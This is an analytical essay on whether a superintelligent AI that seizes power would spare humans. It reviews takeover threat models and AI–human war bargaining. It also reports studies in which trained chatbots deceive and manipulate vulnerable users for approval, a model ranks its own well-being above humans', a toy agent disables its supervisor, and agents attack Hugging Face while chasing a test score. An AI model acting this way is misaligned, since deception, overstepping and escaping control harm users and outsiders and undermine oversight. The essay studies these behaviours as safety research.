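Some critics question whether a superintelligence that cared slightly about humans would devote a small share of its resources to them. A shopper who likes apples a little and peaches a lot buys only peaches. A billionth of everything a superintelligence could reach might be a galaxy, and a system that valued human survival as much as one extra solar system would choose the galaxy over human survival.

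Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of caring, in which the system would give up a tiny share of its resources, however large it is in absolute terms. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people would refuse to kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. His 85% therefore depends on how an AI's motives work as well as on what the AI cares about. One critic thinks this kind of motive is a poor fit for systems trained by reinforcement learning.

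Another reader put the chance of even slight care at no more than 10–15%, with only about 1% coming from preferences the AI acquired in training. He argued that if developers could make a superintelligence care about people in a way that survived extreme optimisation, they could probably have prevented the takeover too. This is a good objection if care is hard to instil and only appears when alignment research goes well, but Greenblatt thinks ordinary commercial training could produce a little care by accident.

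Levin, another of Greenblatt's critics, thinks outcomes will cluster at two extremes. He gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills less than 1% of people, a 29% chance that it kills everyone or leaves only a tiny fraction alive in something like a zoo, and an 8% chance of anything in between. These figures include futures without a takeover. If there is a takeover, he expects about 89% of people to die.

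Levin's main reason is that people would fight back if the oceans were about to boil. They would either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. He also observes that defences tend to fail suddenly, as when a pandemic overwhelms the hospitals that had been keeping most patients alive. Among airliner accidents that kill anyone, about half kill everyone on board, and few kill an intermediate share. He doubts that a rogue AI would calmly weigh human lives against distant galaxies, because current models that defy people often seem to be confused or playing a malicious character.

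His argument about resistance works well against the middle of Greenblatt's range, where billions die and the rest live on. It works less well if the AI is so far ahead that resistance doesn't threaten it, because it could then move people into shelters whether they fought or not. How many people die may therefore depend heavily on how large the AI's advantage is when it takes over.

### Alive and permanently powerless

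According to the essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a superintelligence that cared slightly about humans would probably leave them alive and comfortable but permanently without power. The essay compares the care needed to what people might feel about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most people would probably not want the octopuses to die out or suffer if letting them live well were completely safe and took almost no resources.

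People treat farm animals badly because they want something from them. A superintelligence with fully developed technology would want nothing from humans, so it would have no practical reason to make them miserable. Once it had set aside some matter and energy for humans, it could make their lives about as good as those resources allowed.

The small allotment would still limit what people could become. None could ever grow into a mind as powerful as those in charge, because they would not have enough matter to build one. In the very distant future, when usable energy runs low everywhere, a civilisation with a tiny share would have to shrink or end sooner than one with a larger share. A superintelligence that cared slightly about people would therefore permanently provide for their welfare without giving them a say.

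A commenter objected that this outcome requires a narrow range of care, because a little less would mean extinction and a little more would mean sharing power. But the range may be wide. If preserving Earth takes a billionth of the system's resources and a real share of power would take a hundredth, the system's care could vary by a factor of ten million without changing the outcome, assuming it cares in the proportional way Greenblatt describes.

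A bigger problem is that the system might be willing to wait. In the discussion below the essay, its author accepts that a sufficiently stingy superintelligence could let everyone alive today die, keep a record of human genes and culture, and recreate humanity when it was more convenient.

### Does intelligence bring moral insight?

A more ambitious hope is that a superintelligence would understand morality better than we do and act accordingly. Rafizadeh, a political scientist, writes in an opinion article that the most intelligent people he meets are often among the kindest. He suggests that a much greater intelligence might discover that cruelty and domination are self-defeating. But he says he is not using the usual definition of intelligence. If his definition includes kindness, a system's skill at chip design or military strategy does not show that it will be kind. And domination is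 self-defeating mainly when victims can retaliate, but humans could not retaliate against a superintelligence that had already secured its power.

*The Superwisdom Thesis* argues from self-improvement that a system able to recognise better designs would also recognise beauty and moral value. Bees and engineers, for example, both use hexagonal cells because these enclose the most area with the least wall. The essay holds that things are objectively valuable if they help complex systems exist and develop. On this view, a superintelligence would see that turning all life on Earth into computer hardware would destroy something valuable.

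But hexagons are better only for someone who wants to save on walls. A builder paid by the metre of wall would choose another shape, and would need just as much geometry to design it. So a system's skill at design does not determine what it wants. Even if complexity were valuable in itself, a superintelligence might decide that a machine civilisation was more complex than the human one it replaced.

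Moral realism offers a better argument. If there are moral facts, a superintelligence would probably be better than people at discovering them. The argument also requires that it be motivated by what it discovered. Some philosophers think this motivation would follow automatically, because no agent can sincerely judge that an act is wrong without having some motive to avoid it.

This helps less than it might seem to. An indifferent system could still know exactly which acts humans call wrong and what the best moral philosophers would conclude after a thousand years of argument. These philosophers might say the system was not making sincere moral judgments, but it would be just as capable of building factories over our cities.

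The moral facts would also have to favour humans. Conitzer thinks that if moral realism were true, we would have a reason to feel more comfortable about leaving our future to a superintelligence. But he asks what we would do if it turned out to be right to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with a society of lizards. People who hope that AI will be moral usually assume it will agree with them that humanity should survive.

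The orthogonality thesis allows that the minds people build may turn out to be benevolent, but nobody knows how to test this in advance. This makes it dangerous to follow the advice in *The Superwisdom Thesis*, which treats attempts to control superintelligence as the greatest risk of all. Abandoning control could be fatal if the paper is wrong, and if it is right, a system wise enough to recognise objective value should also understand why people took precautions.

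### Hinton's mothers

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, wants developers to build care into AI deliberately. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that any smart AI agent would quickly adopt the goals of staying alive and gaining more control (Fortune, 2025). He does not think people can solve this by trying to dominate AI systems. The only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. According to Entrepreneur, he said that AI will replace him if it is not going to parent him.

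He repeated the idea in Toronto in 2026. According to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it's our mother*, he said developers need to make AI systems "care more about us than they do about themselves". He added that only caring systems could protect people from rogue ones, and called the proposal the best he could do so far.

Hinton is asking for far more than a trillionth. A system that put people before its own survival would have a reason not to kill them even when killing them would help it win power. Greenblatt expects tiny motives to fail in that situation. The system might still take power for people's own good, as parents respond to small children's needs but often overrule them. One of Hinton's slides in Toronto said that the AI should want humans to realise their "full but rather limited potential". If his proposal worked, it would secure people's welfare but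 not necessarily their inclusion.

Boran (2026), in *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, criticises Hinton for relying on a dated view of motherhood and calls for governance and accountability instead. She quotes his remark that you can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother". He considers this an advantage of the mother, but it would leave people with no way to dismiss a system whose idea of good care was mistaken.

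Hinton has said he does not know how to build such a system. Developers would have to give it a motive that responds to how people are actually doing, including people it has never met. That motive would have to outrank all the system's other goals and stay in place whatever the system learned later. Hinton replied "Not really" when someone asked him in November 2025 whether work on this had begun.

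### A first attempt at building care

A year later, Balogh (2026) tried to build a very simple version of this proposal in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*. In his simulated world, a few people sometimes get thirsty, and a neural network, the "child", has two steps to bring each of them water. It can instead do a task of its own for a reward. At first, a second network, the "mother", supervises the child and blocks harmful actions. Balogh then removes the mother and checks whether the child still looks after people.

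He first proves that care will not appear by itself if nothing in the network's objective or inputs depends on what happens to the people. Such a network learns exactly the same way if the labels for harm and help are reversed. The proof does not cover language models, which learn from text full of information about harm and help.

Penalising harm may not prevent it, because a large enough reward can outweigh any fixed penalty. In Balogh's world, the network gets a reward of 3 in thanks for bringing someone water. If the penalty for letting someone go thirsty is 10, the network will let them go thirsty once the reward for its own task exceeds 13. A penalty of 1,000 only raises that threshold to 1,003.

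Balogh therefore uses a veto. The network learns to score how acceptable each action is for the people it affects, and it may choose only from the acceptable ones, however rewarding the others are. The score has to account for an action's later effects. Suppose the water is poisoned and there are two steps left. Doing nothing harms nobody yet, but it leaves too little time to replace the water and serve it, so the veto allows only replacing the water at once. Networks with this kind of veto caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes, even though they kept learning after the mother had left.

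The method also has weak points. If 37.5% of the training signal for the acceptability score comes from a source that approves of everything, the veto can start to let the network leave people thirsty, and at 50% it can start to let the network give them poison. In a version where the child could switch off its mother during training, it did so when the reward for helping was less than about 82% of the reward for its own task.

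Balogh does not claim that his guarantees extend beyond the small worlds he specifies. He also has to define harm in advance, and in the main experiment his definition covers only thirst and poisoning. A definition for human life in general would need to cover far more, and the veto would not protect anything the definition left out.

A veto also differs from a mother's care. Balogh's network may still prefer its own task to bringing water, and it brings the water because the veto leaves it no other choice. Hinton expects that a caring superintelligence could switch off its care but would not want to. Balogh protects the veto from the network's later learning and has no general result on whether the network would keep the veto if it could remove it.

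## What present AI systems do when human welfare conflicts with their objective

Balogh's network only had to carry water in a toy world. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to much larger models, and researchers have tried to find out how those models treat human welfare. Some ask models to choose between outcomes and infer from the choices what the models value. Others train models to win approval, sales or votes and examine the effects on the people involved.

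### Measuring what a model prefers

For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked each model which it preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The models included GPT-4o, which then powered ChatGPT, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one sample question, the model must choose between saving a child from a terminal illness and saving an OpenAI model from permanent deletion.

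Mazeika and colleagues usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the two outcomes. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often answered "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often answered "B". Averaging over both orders turns these answers into an even split, which they treat as indifference.

They then placed all the outcomes on a single scale. Their statistical model assumes that the utility of each outcome varies around an average μ, with variance σ². The probability of choosing outcome x over outcome y is

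P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the gap between the two averages into a probability. If the averages are equal, the model chooses each outcome half the time. If they differ by the square root in the formula, it chooses the outcome with the higher average about 84% of the time. A computer searches for the averages and variances that best match all the recorded choices.

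No scale can represent a model's preferences if it prefers a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot, and a parrot to a kayak. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three options contained such a cycle, and the scale generally fitted the preferences of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

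### Exchange rates between lives

To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people in each outcome. For each group of people, they fitted the curve

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

where N is the number of people, a measures how strongly the model responds to numbers, and b sets the height of the curve. The exchange rate between two groups comes from finding the numbers at which their curves give equal utility.

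Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and the well-being of other AI systems above that of some humans. They note that the model may deny favouring one country's people if asked directly.

An exchange rate, even one of ten to one, does not show by itself how strongly a model favours one group, because it also depends heavily on how the model responds to the number of lives. As an invented example, suppose that two models each choose one Japanese life over one American life about 75% of the time. With the square root in the first formula set to 1, this means a utility gap of about 0.69. If a is the same for both nationalities, the exchange rate is e^(0.69/a). A model with a = 1 would accept two American lives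 for one Japanese life, while a model with a = 0.3 would demand ten. The two models have the same bias when the numbers are equal, but the second gives less weight to additional lives.

Even at a ratio of ten to one, GPT-4o preferred that Americans live. Taken at face value, this would support Christiano's view that AI may care about people at least slightly. But a model gives up nothing by choosing "A" in a hypothetical question, so the answers can't show what a system would sacrifice to keep anyone alive. The comparisons between humans and AI systems are more worrying, because a superintelligence that really ranked its own well-being above people's might sacrifice people whenever the two conflicted.

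### How stable are the answers?

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether superficial changes affected the results for GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors, reworded the request, relabelled the options and put questions after long passages of computer code. The models' rankings stayed much the same.

Other researchers have found models' values to be less stable. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) criticises the common practice of testing a moral preference with a single phrasing, because several phrasings reveal important inconsistencies. According to the literature review in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), Rozen and colleagues found that the apparent consistency of a model's values depends strongly on how researchers elicit them.

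*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that preferences like those Mazeika and colleagues measured persist when the form of a question changes, but argues that the context in which people deploy a model can change them. A model might therefore weigh lives differently as a chat assistant than as the manager of a hospital or an economy. To predict how it would run the country in our example, we would want to test it in that role.

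*A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) examines unequal treatment in a more practical decision, how much to compensate someone for a one-hour delay. The amounts the models gave varied by country. Some variation is reasonable because wages and living costs differ, and the paper takes no position on what would be fair. But the amounts also differed between models, and rewording the question changed some models' answers much more than others'.

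In *Need or Reputation?* (2026), models decided which of two people should receive academic resources. Small open models favoured people from the Global North, while others had what the paper calls a "pro-equity bias". Claude declined to choose in 3.3% of cases, explaining that a decision based only on nationality would be discriminatory, but it made such a decision in the vast majority of the other cases.

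So models other than GPT-4o also treat people unequally by nationality, but models do not all favour the same people. These papers measure something much less serious than a willingness to let people die. A model that awards more compensation for a delay in Switzerland than in Malawi may only be taking account of wages.

### Do stated preferences motivate models?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether these preferences motivate models outside the choice experiments. They gave models realistic tasks and offered to reward good work with outcomes the models had rated highly. If the preferences work like goals, such an offer might improve the work, as a bonus can motivate an employee.

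They concluded that researchers should not treat coherent preferences in choice experiments as evidence that those preferences have incentive value or affect behaviour elsewhere. This weakens the case that GPT-4o would act on its exchange rates. The museum question doesn't resolve the objection, because naming a painting in a hypothetical fire is still only a statement.

However, a model that doesn't respond to incentives could still have goals. It might already be doing its best work, or it might not treat the promised reward as real. A person who cares deeply about saving whales probably wouldn't write a better report because a stranger promised to save one. A better test is to train a system on a reward that conflicts with someone's welfare and observe what it does.

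### Training a chatbot to win approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on feedback from simulated users. Companies have commercial reasons to train models on real users' ratings, because ratings cost nothing to collect and satisfied users tend to come back.

The main experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round of conversations, Williams and colleagues trained the chatbot towards replies that had earned a thumbs-up and away from those that had earned a thumbs-down. They then collected a new round of conversations with the updated chatbot. They used four situations:

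- A user tells the chatbot about a harmful temptation, such as drug use, and wants encouragement.
- A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails and the user cannot see the failure.
- A user is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time.
- A user asks a political question that gives away the user's own opinion.

In the first experiments, harmful replies could win over every simulated user. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to encourage the harmful temptation, claim that the booking had succeeded, leave out the dangers of the new activity, and agree with extreme political opinions. The same approach made Google's Gemma 2 models more harmful, including one with 27 billion parameters.

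Most real people would not thank a chatbot for encouraging an addiction, so Williams and colleagues repeated the first situation with a group of users in which only 2% responded well to such encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background information and encouraged their harmful plans, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. In the main version, this information described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without that description.

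This happens because the chatbot earns the most reward by encouraging only the 2% of users who approve of encouragement. Encouraging everyone would lose the approval of the other 98%, and encouraging nobody would miss the approval of the 2%. In a country of thirty million people, 2% is 600,000. A government that checked only average satisfaction could see it rise while the system harmed the people least able to protect themselves.

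### Why the harm was hard to prevent

Williams and colleagues added examples of safe behaviour throughout training, but the harmful behaviour decreased little, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations it judged harmful from the chatbot's training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every case.

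The booking conversations show how a filter can backfire. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, which users would eventually have discovered was false. Instead, it began to discourage people from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination, which is harder to recognise as dishonest.

Standard tests could miss the problem too. Williams and colleagues measured toxicity and *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and often found little change from the original model. When only 2% of users were susceptible, they found no difference. The additional safety training improved some test scores but did not make the chatbot much less harmful in the conversations where the problem arose.

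When one of the trained chatbots was made to write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so this is weak evidence about the chatbot's motives. It is better evidence that reading a system's explanations can't establish that it cares about people.

The main weakness of these experiments is the lack of real users, partly because exposing people to such a chatbot would raise ethical problems. Williams and colleagues also admit that the third situation is unrealistic, since it assumes users have a good experience after doing something harmful. They chose situations in which they expected harmful replies to earn approval, so their results are strong evidence that training can find and exploit such situations, but do not show how common those situations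 are.

### Competing for customers, votes and attention

A company that avoids these tactics may still have to compete with one that uses them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied this pressure by training two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over simulated audiences. The title comes from an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about competition that leaves everyone worse off.

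In the sales experiment, a model wrote pairs of pitches for real Amazon products. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 customers with different personalities, who gave their opinions and chose between the pitches. El and Zou trained the model on the more popular pitch, and in one version they also trained it to predict the customers' opinions. They did the same with campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the results for false claims and other problems.

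The table gives the results for the version that also learned from opinions. A win rate of 50% would mean the audience had no preference between the trained model and the original.

| Task and problem | Model | Win rate after training | Share with the problem before | Share with the problem after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
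| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

In five of the six rows, false or misleading claims became more common, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, a material the product description did not mention. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the news article said at least 78.

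The exception is Llama on social media, where it became both more popular and more accurate, so competition doesn't always make models less honest. Qwen's sales results are also weak evidence of a trade-off between honesty and success, because it gained almost no customers. Its misleading pitches rose from about 9 to about 13 in 1,024.

El and Zou's headline figures make the effect look larger and neater than it was. The largest increase in disinformation, 188.6%, was a rise from 1.66% to 4.79% of Qwen's posts. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two versions of Llama trained differently. In the version with the 6.3-point gain, misrepresentation rose by 5.7%, from 2.28% to 2.41% of its pitches.

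The results also depended on how El and Zou described the simulated audience. When they used age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, misrepresentation in sales and populist language in campaigns still increased on average. Disinformation in campaigns stayed level on average, and posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour became slightly less common.

The gain in persuasiveness carried over to human participants, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or about 56%. But GPT-4o detected no misrepresentation in more than 97% of the trained model's pitches, so most of this advantage probably came from better writing. The experiment shows that competitive training can increase persuasion and deception together, but not that a seller has to deceive customers to win them.

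### The update that OpenAI withdrew

A similar problem reached users in April 2025. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first post about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

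The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes the company's earlier admission that "we focused too much on short-term feedback". Since OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, we can't tell how much of the problem came from the ratings.

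OpenAI's tests before the release had mostly given good results, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly wrong, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. It trusted the positive signals from users and launched the update, which it later called "the wrong call". The users' approval was a proxy for their welfare, and it could stay high while the model became worse for some of them.

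This case is better evidence than the simulations about what commercial training can do, since it involved a widely used product and nobody designed it to show harm. It is weaker evidence about how badly people suffered, because OpenAI gives no estimate of how many users were harmed. The company has since said it will treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a model's launch, even when user trials look good.

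### Agents focused on their score

A system can also harm outsiders who have no part in its training. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' behaviour in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that the attack seemed to come mainly from the agents' attempts to understand how an automated program would score them. Agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks.

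The investigators relied heavily on AI tools to read more than a thousand long records, and these tools were often unreliable, so the account of the agents' motives is uncertain. If it is right, the agents did not need any ill will towards Hugging Face to attack it. The incident is stronger evidence of how far a system may go for a high score than an answer to a hypothetical question, but the agents did not have to choose between their score and a person's life.

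### From present models to a superintelligence

GPT-4o's exchange rates are a poor forecast of a superintelligence's values, because training can change a model's preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. For each question, six simulated Americans with profiles based on census data voted. The model's agreement with the majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Williams and colleagues made another small Llama model more harmful by rewarding it for approval. A superintelligence's values may depend more on what its own developers reward than on the preferences today's chatbots express.

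But changing a model's answers is easier than showing that its goals have changed. Zhou and Ackerman's warning applies to desirable preferences as well as alarming ones, so a model that gives the assembly's answers might not act on them when it would gain by acting differently. To find out, a developer would have to test the model in situations where protecting people lowered its reward, including situations unlike those in its training.

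Trends among current models also do not establish whether a superintelligence would preserve human welfare. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be more opposed to AI gaining power through force, which is reassuring. They also found that larger models were more opposed to future changes in their own values, which would be dangerous if those values were wrong. Both findings concern stated preferences, and Mazeika and colleagues say the second does not show that present models actively resist correction. Applying either trend to a superintelligence would mean extrapolating far beyond any model they tested.

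Good behaviour by current systems is also hard to interpret because people can still retrain them or switch them off. A system whose goal is human welfare would treat people well under these conditions, but so might one that behaves well only to avoid correction. Bad behaviour is somewhat more informative. If mild training for approval can lead a small model to exploit vulnerable users, we have no reason to assume that stronger optimisation for the same reward would fix the problem. Williams and colleagues expect more powerful training methods to make manipulation more effective.

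However, a superintelligence that had secured its power might have no reason to manipulate anyone. The chatbots in these experiments flattered and deceived people because their reward depended on human approval. A system that no longer needed this approval could ignore people. The experiments are therefore more relevant to the period before a takeover, when people still decide which systems to use and how much power to give them.

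## Whether bargains, law or outside observers could protect humans

A superintelligence that neither needed people nor cared about them might still spare them if it stood to lose too much by killing them. People could fight back and destroy things it wanted. The law might let it gain more from trade than from war. It might also worry that somebody more powerful would one day punish it for killing its makers.

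### The most that people could bargain for

In a negotiation, each side's *best alternative to agreement* is what it can expect if the talks fail, and a selfish negotiator will not accept less. If a superintelligence can remove humanity, its alternative is to do that and keep whatever survives. It would therefore never leave people more than it would lose by removing them, counting the damage from the fight and the risk of defeat.

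In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein suppose that a war between humans and AIs would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can then expect 40% from a war, so both prefer any division that gives each of them more than that. Under such a division, humans would get less than 60%.

More generally, if the AI would win with probability p and the war would destroy a share d of all resources, the most people can obtain is

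1 − p(1 − d)

The table applies this formula to Salib and Goldstein's example and then to three invented stages at which the AI is stronger.

| AI's chance of winning | Share the war destroys | What the AI expects from war | Most that people can obtain | What people expect from war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| 90% | 10% | 81% | 19% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% | 98% | 2% | 1% |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 99.98% | 0.02% | 0.01% |

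A skilful AI could push people down towards the last column, because they would still do slightly better by accepting than by fighting.

Barnett thinks a misaligned AI would probably prefer a settlement to a war, and that people could live well on a very small share. Whether a small share is enough depends on what the parties are dividing. Two percent of a galaxy would be more than enough. But even at the population density of Bangladesh, eight billion people would need about 4% of the Earth's land, so 2% would have room for only half of them.

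The limit matters less if the AI is very patient. Preserving Earth might then mean giving up only a billionth of its eventual resources, so even a one-in-a-million risk of losing everything in a war would be enough reason to leave people alone. But it could also wait until the risk was smaller.

People could try to make an attack more harmful to the AI itself. Salib and Goldstein suggest a "dead hand", a device that would automatically cripple the factories that make advanced AI chips if an AI attacked. They think this would harm the AI much more than it would harm people, who do most of their ordinary computing on other hardware. This could deter a system that depended on those factories, but a superintelligence might disable the device or build factories elsewhere first. People might also set the device off by accident.

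### Would an early agreement last?

Suppose people and an AI have even chances of winning a war and agree to split everything equally. Once the AI's chance of winning reaches 99%, it can expect 98% of everything from a war, but the agreement gives it only half. A purely selfish AI would then break the agreement or demand a new one.

People who saw this coming would have a reason to attack early, and an AI that expected that would have a reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein call this the "Thucydides Trap", after the Greek historian who thought Sparta went to war because it feared the growing power of Athens.

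Barnett argues that rational parties go to war mainly because they misjudge each other's strength, cannot commit to an agreement, or want something they cannot divide. He doubts any of these would apply to humans and AI. He puts the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at around 5%, assuming AI transforms the world this century.

He is probably right about the last reason, because people and machines can divide land and energy. Commitment is a much bigger problem when one side keeps getting stronger. Humanity is also not a single rational party, so one government might accept an AI's offer while another tried to destroy the AI.

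An AI might be able to alter itself so that it wanted to keep its promises. People would then be relying on its values again, and would need some way to check that it had made the change. The AI would also have to trust people. Developers can put a system in staged situations and train false beliefs into it, so it might doubt that they had kept past promises or would keep future ones.

### Giving AI systems what they want cheaply

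Some AI safety researchers propose a more modest bargain for systems that cannot yet take over. Training may give a system unintended preferences that are easy to satisfy, such as a preference for high scores for their own sake. Developers would give such a system a high score after every task unless they caught it undermining their control, and would add a small bonus for good work. This is meant to leave the system with little reason to rebel.

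As an example with invented numbers, suppose a system values the guaranteed score at 99% of what it would gain from a successful takeover, and is 95% sure that the developers will keep providing that score. It would attempt a takeover only if it thought its chance of success was above about 94%. If it expected only a tenth as much from cooperating, it would attempt a takeover at any chance above about 9%.

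The developers would have to find out the system's preferences, which it might hide if it predicted that they would disapprove. It might also put less effort into its work once it was guaranteed a good score. A more serious danger is that the system also has an ambitious goal, such as running the world's steel industry. Satisfying its other preferences would leave it free to concentrate on that goal.

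Even without such a goal, a superintelligence might be 99% sure that it could win. Supporters of this proposal accept that the proposal would not control a system vastly more powerful than humanity, but they hope it would keep earlier systems cooperative while they helped with safety research.

### Why Salib and Goldstein want AI to own property

Under current law, an AI system is the property of the company that made it. If the company discovers that the system has the wrong goals, it can retrain or delete it, and the police and courts will take the company's side. Salib and Goldstein argue that a capable system would expect this and have a reason to attack first. They represent the conflict with the following payoffs:

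| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each side does better by attacking, whether or not the other attacks, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked.

Threatening to punish the AI would not help, because it already expects people to delete it. A legal right not to be deleted might persuade it to work for people instead of attacking them, but whatever the AI gained from this right would reduce what people got from it by the same amount. In the model, the AI must receive more than 1,000 units to prefer obedience, and people must keep more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting the AI to leaving it alone. Both conditions can be met when there are 5,000 units to share, but not when there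 are 3,999. People might also withdraw the right later.

Salib and Goldstein think contracts would work better, because both sides gain from a good trade. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, because the winner of a war would leave no court where the loser could sue. But an AI could agree to design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could enforce that. The AI would also need the right to own what it earned and to sue anyone who damaged it.

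Each trade in the model is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking, so an AI that expected trade to continue would have a reason not to attack.

Salib and Goldstein support this with evidence about people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. A review of research on trade and war found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. This is good evidence that trade can make people less violent, but weaker evidence about a superintelligence, because none of these groups could kill the other at almost no risk to itself and replace the other's workers with machines.

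### Where the model breaks down

The model assumes the AI is patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out *discounting*, or valuing later benefits less than earlier ones, and say that including it would generally just increase the number of trades required. That is true only if the discounting is mild. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3,000, so attacking for 5,000 is still the better choice.

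The model also gives the winner of a war a fixed prize, whereas an AI that won could keep using what it had captured. We should therefore compare its gains from trading with people forever against its gains from using their land, energy and computers forever. Salib and Goldstein recognise part of this problem, accepting that an AI short of energy might let people starve, while one short of chips might hire people to look after its computers. They also accept that trading resources would protect people only until the AI had bought what it wanted.

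Even if both sides would do better under peace than war, each will keep the peace only if it expects the other to do so. An AI that expects people to attack should still attack. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help here too, because granting them would let people show that they intend to cooperate.

But an AI could use its rights to become rich and attack later. Salib and Goldstein would therefore forbid AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight and from buying weapons or political influence. They would also not give these systems a right to privacy or a right to copy themselves. A system that broke these rules could lose its money or its right to make certain contracts, which would be a real punishment once it had something to lose.

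People could enforce these rules only while they were strong enough. Salib and Goldstein's proposal is mainly for systems of roughly human ability, although they think some superintelligences might also have reasons to trade. They write that if the first AI systems considered for rights could overpower humanity at almost no risk, "We are dead either way." The proposal is therefore more useful for avoiding a war before superintelligence is developed than for restraining a superintelligence that is already dominant.

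### Who would own anything?

If the peace lasted, whether people benefited would depend largely on what they owned. Suppose the economy grew a hundredfold while the human share of it fell to 10%. People would be ten times richer on average, but if machines had also pushed wages below the price of food, anyone who owned nothing would starve unless somebody helped.

In the country of thirty million, a public fund could own the machines and pay everyone a dividend, although the people who ran the fund might have all the power. If three hundred families owned the machines, everyone else would depend on those families. The people most likely to be left out are those who now live on their wages, children who will inherit nothing, and anyone whose government can confiscate property at will.

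A government could tax the AI systems to support these people. But like the right not to be deleted, this would benefit one side at the other's expense, so the systems would have a reason to resist it. Salib and Goldstein point out that governments rarely tax foreign companies so heavily that their property becomes worthless, because that would destroy the benefits of trade. An AI that controlled the government might treat people just as leniently, but only while they had something to trade. Like those companies, people could also end up with secure property but no vote.

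The best reason for a dominant group of AI systems to respect human property is that they might need the same rules among themselves. If one of them seized a farmer's land, the others might wonder whether it would take their property next. In an open letter to future AI, Chakrabarti (2025) similarly argues that an AI unsure of staying dominant should respect others' property so that others are more likely to respect its own.

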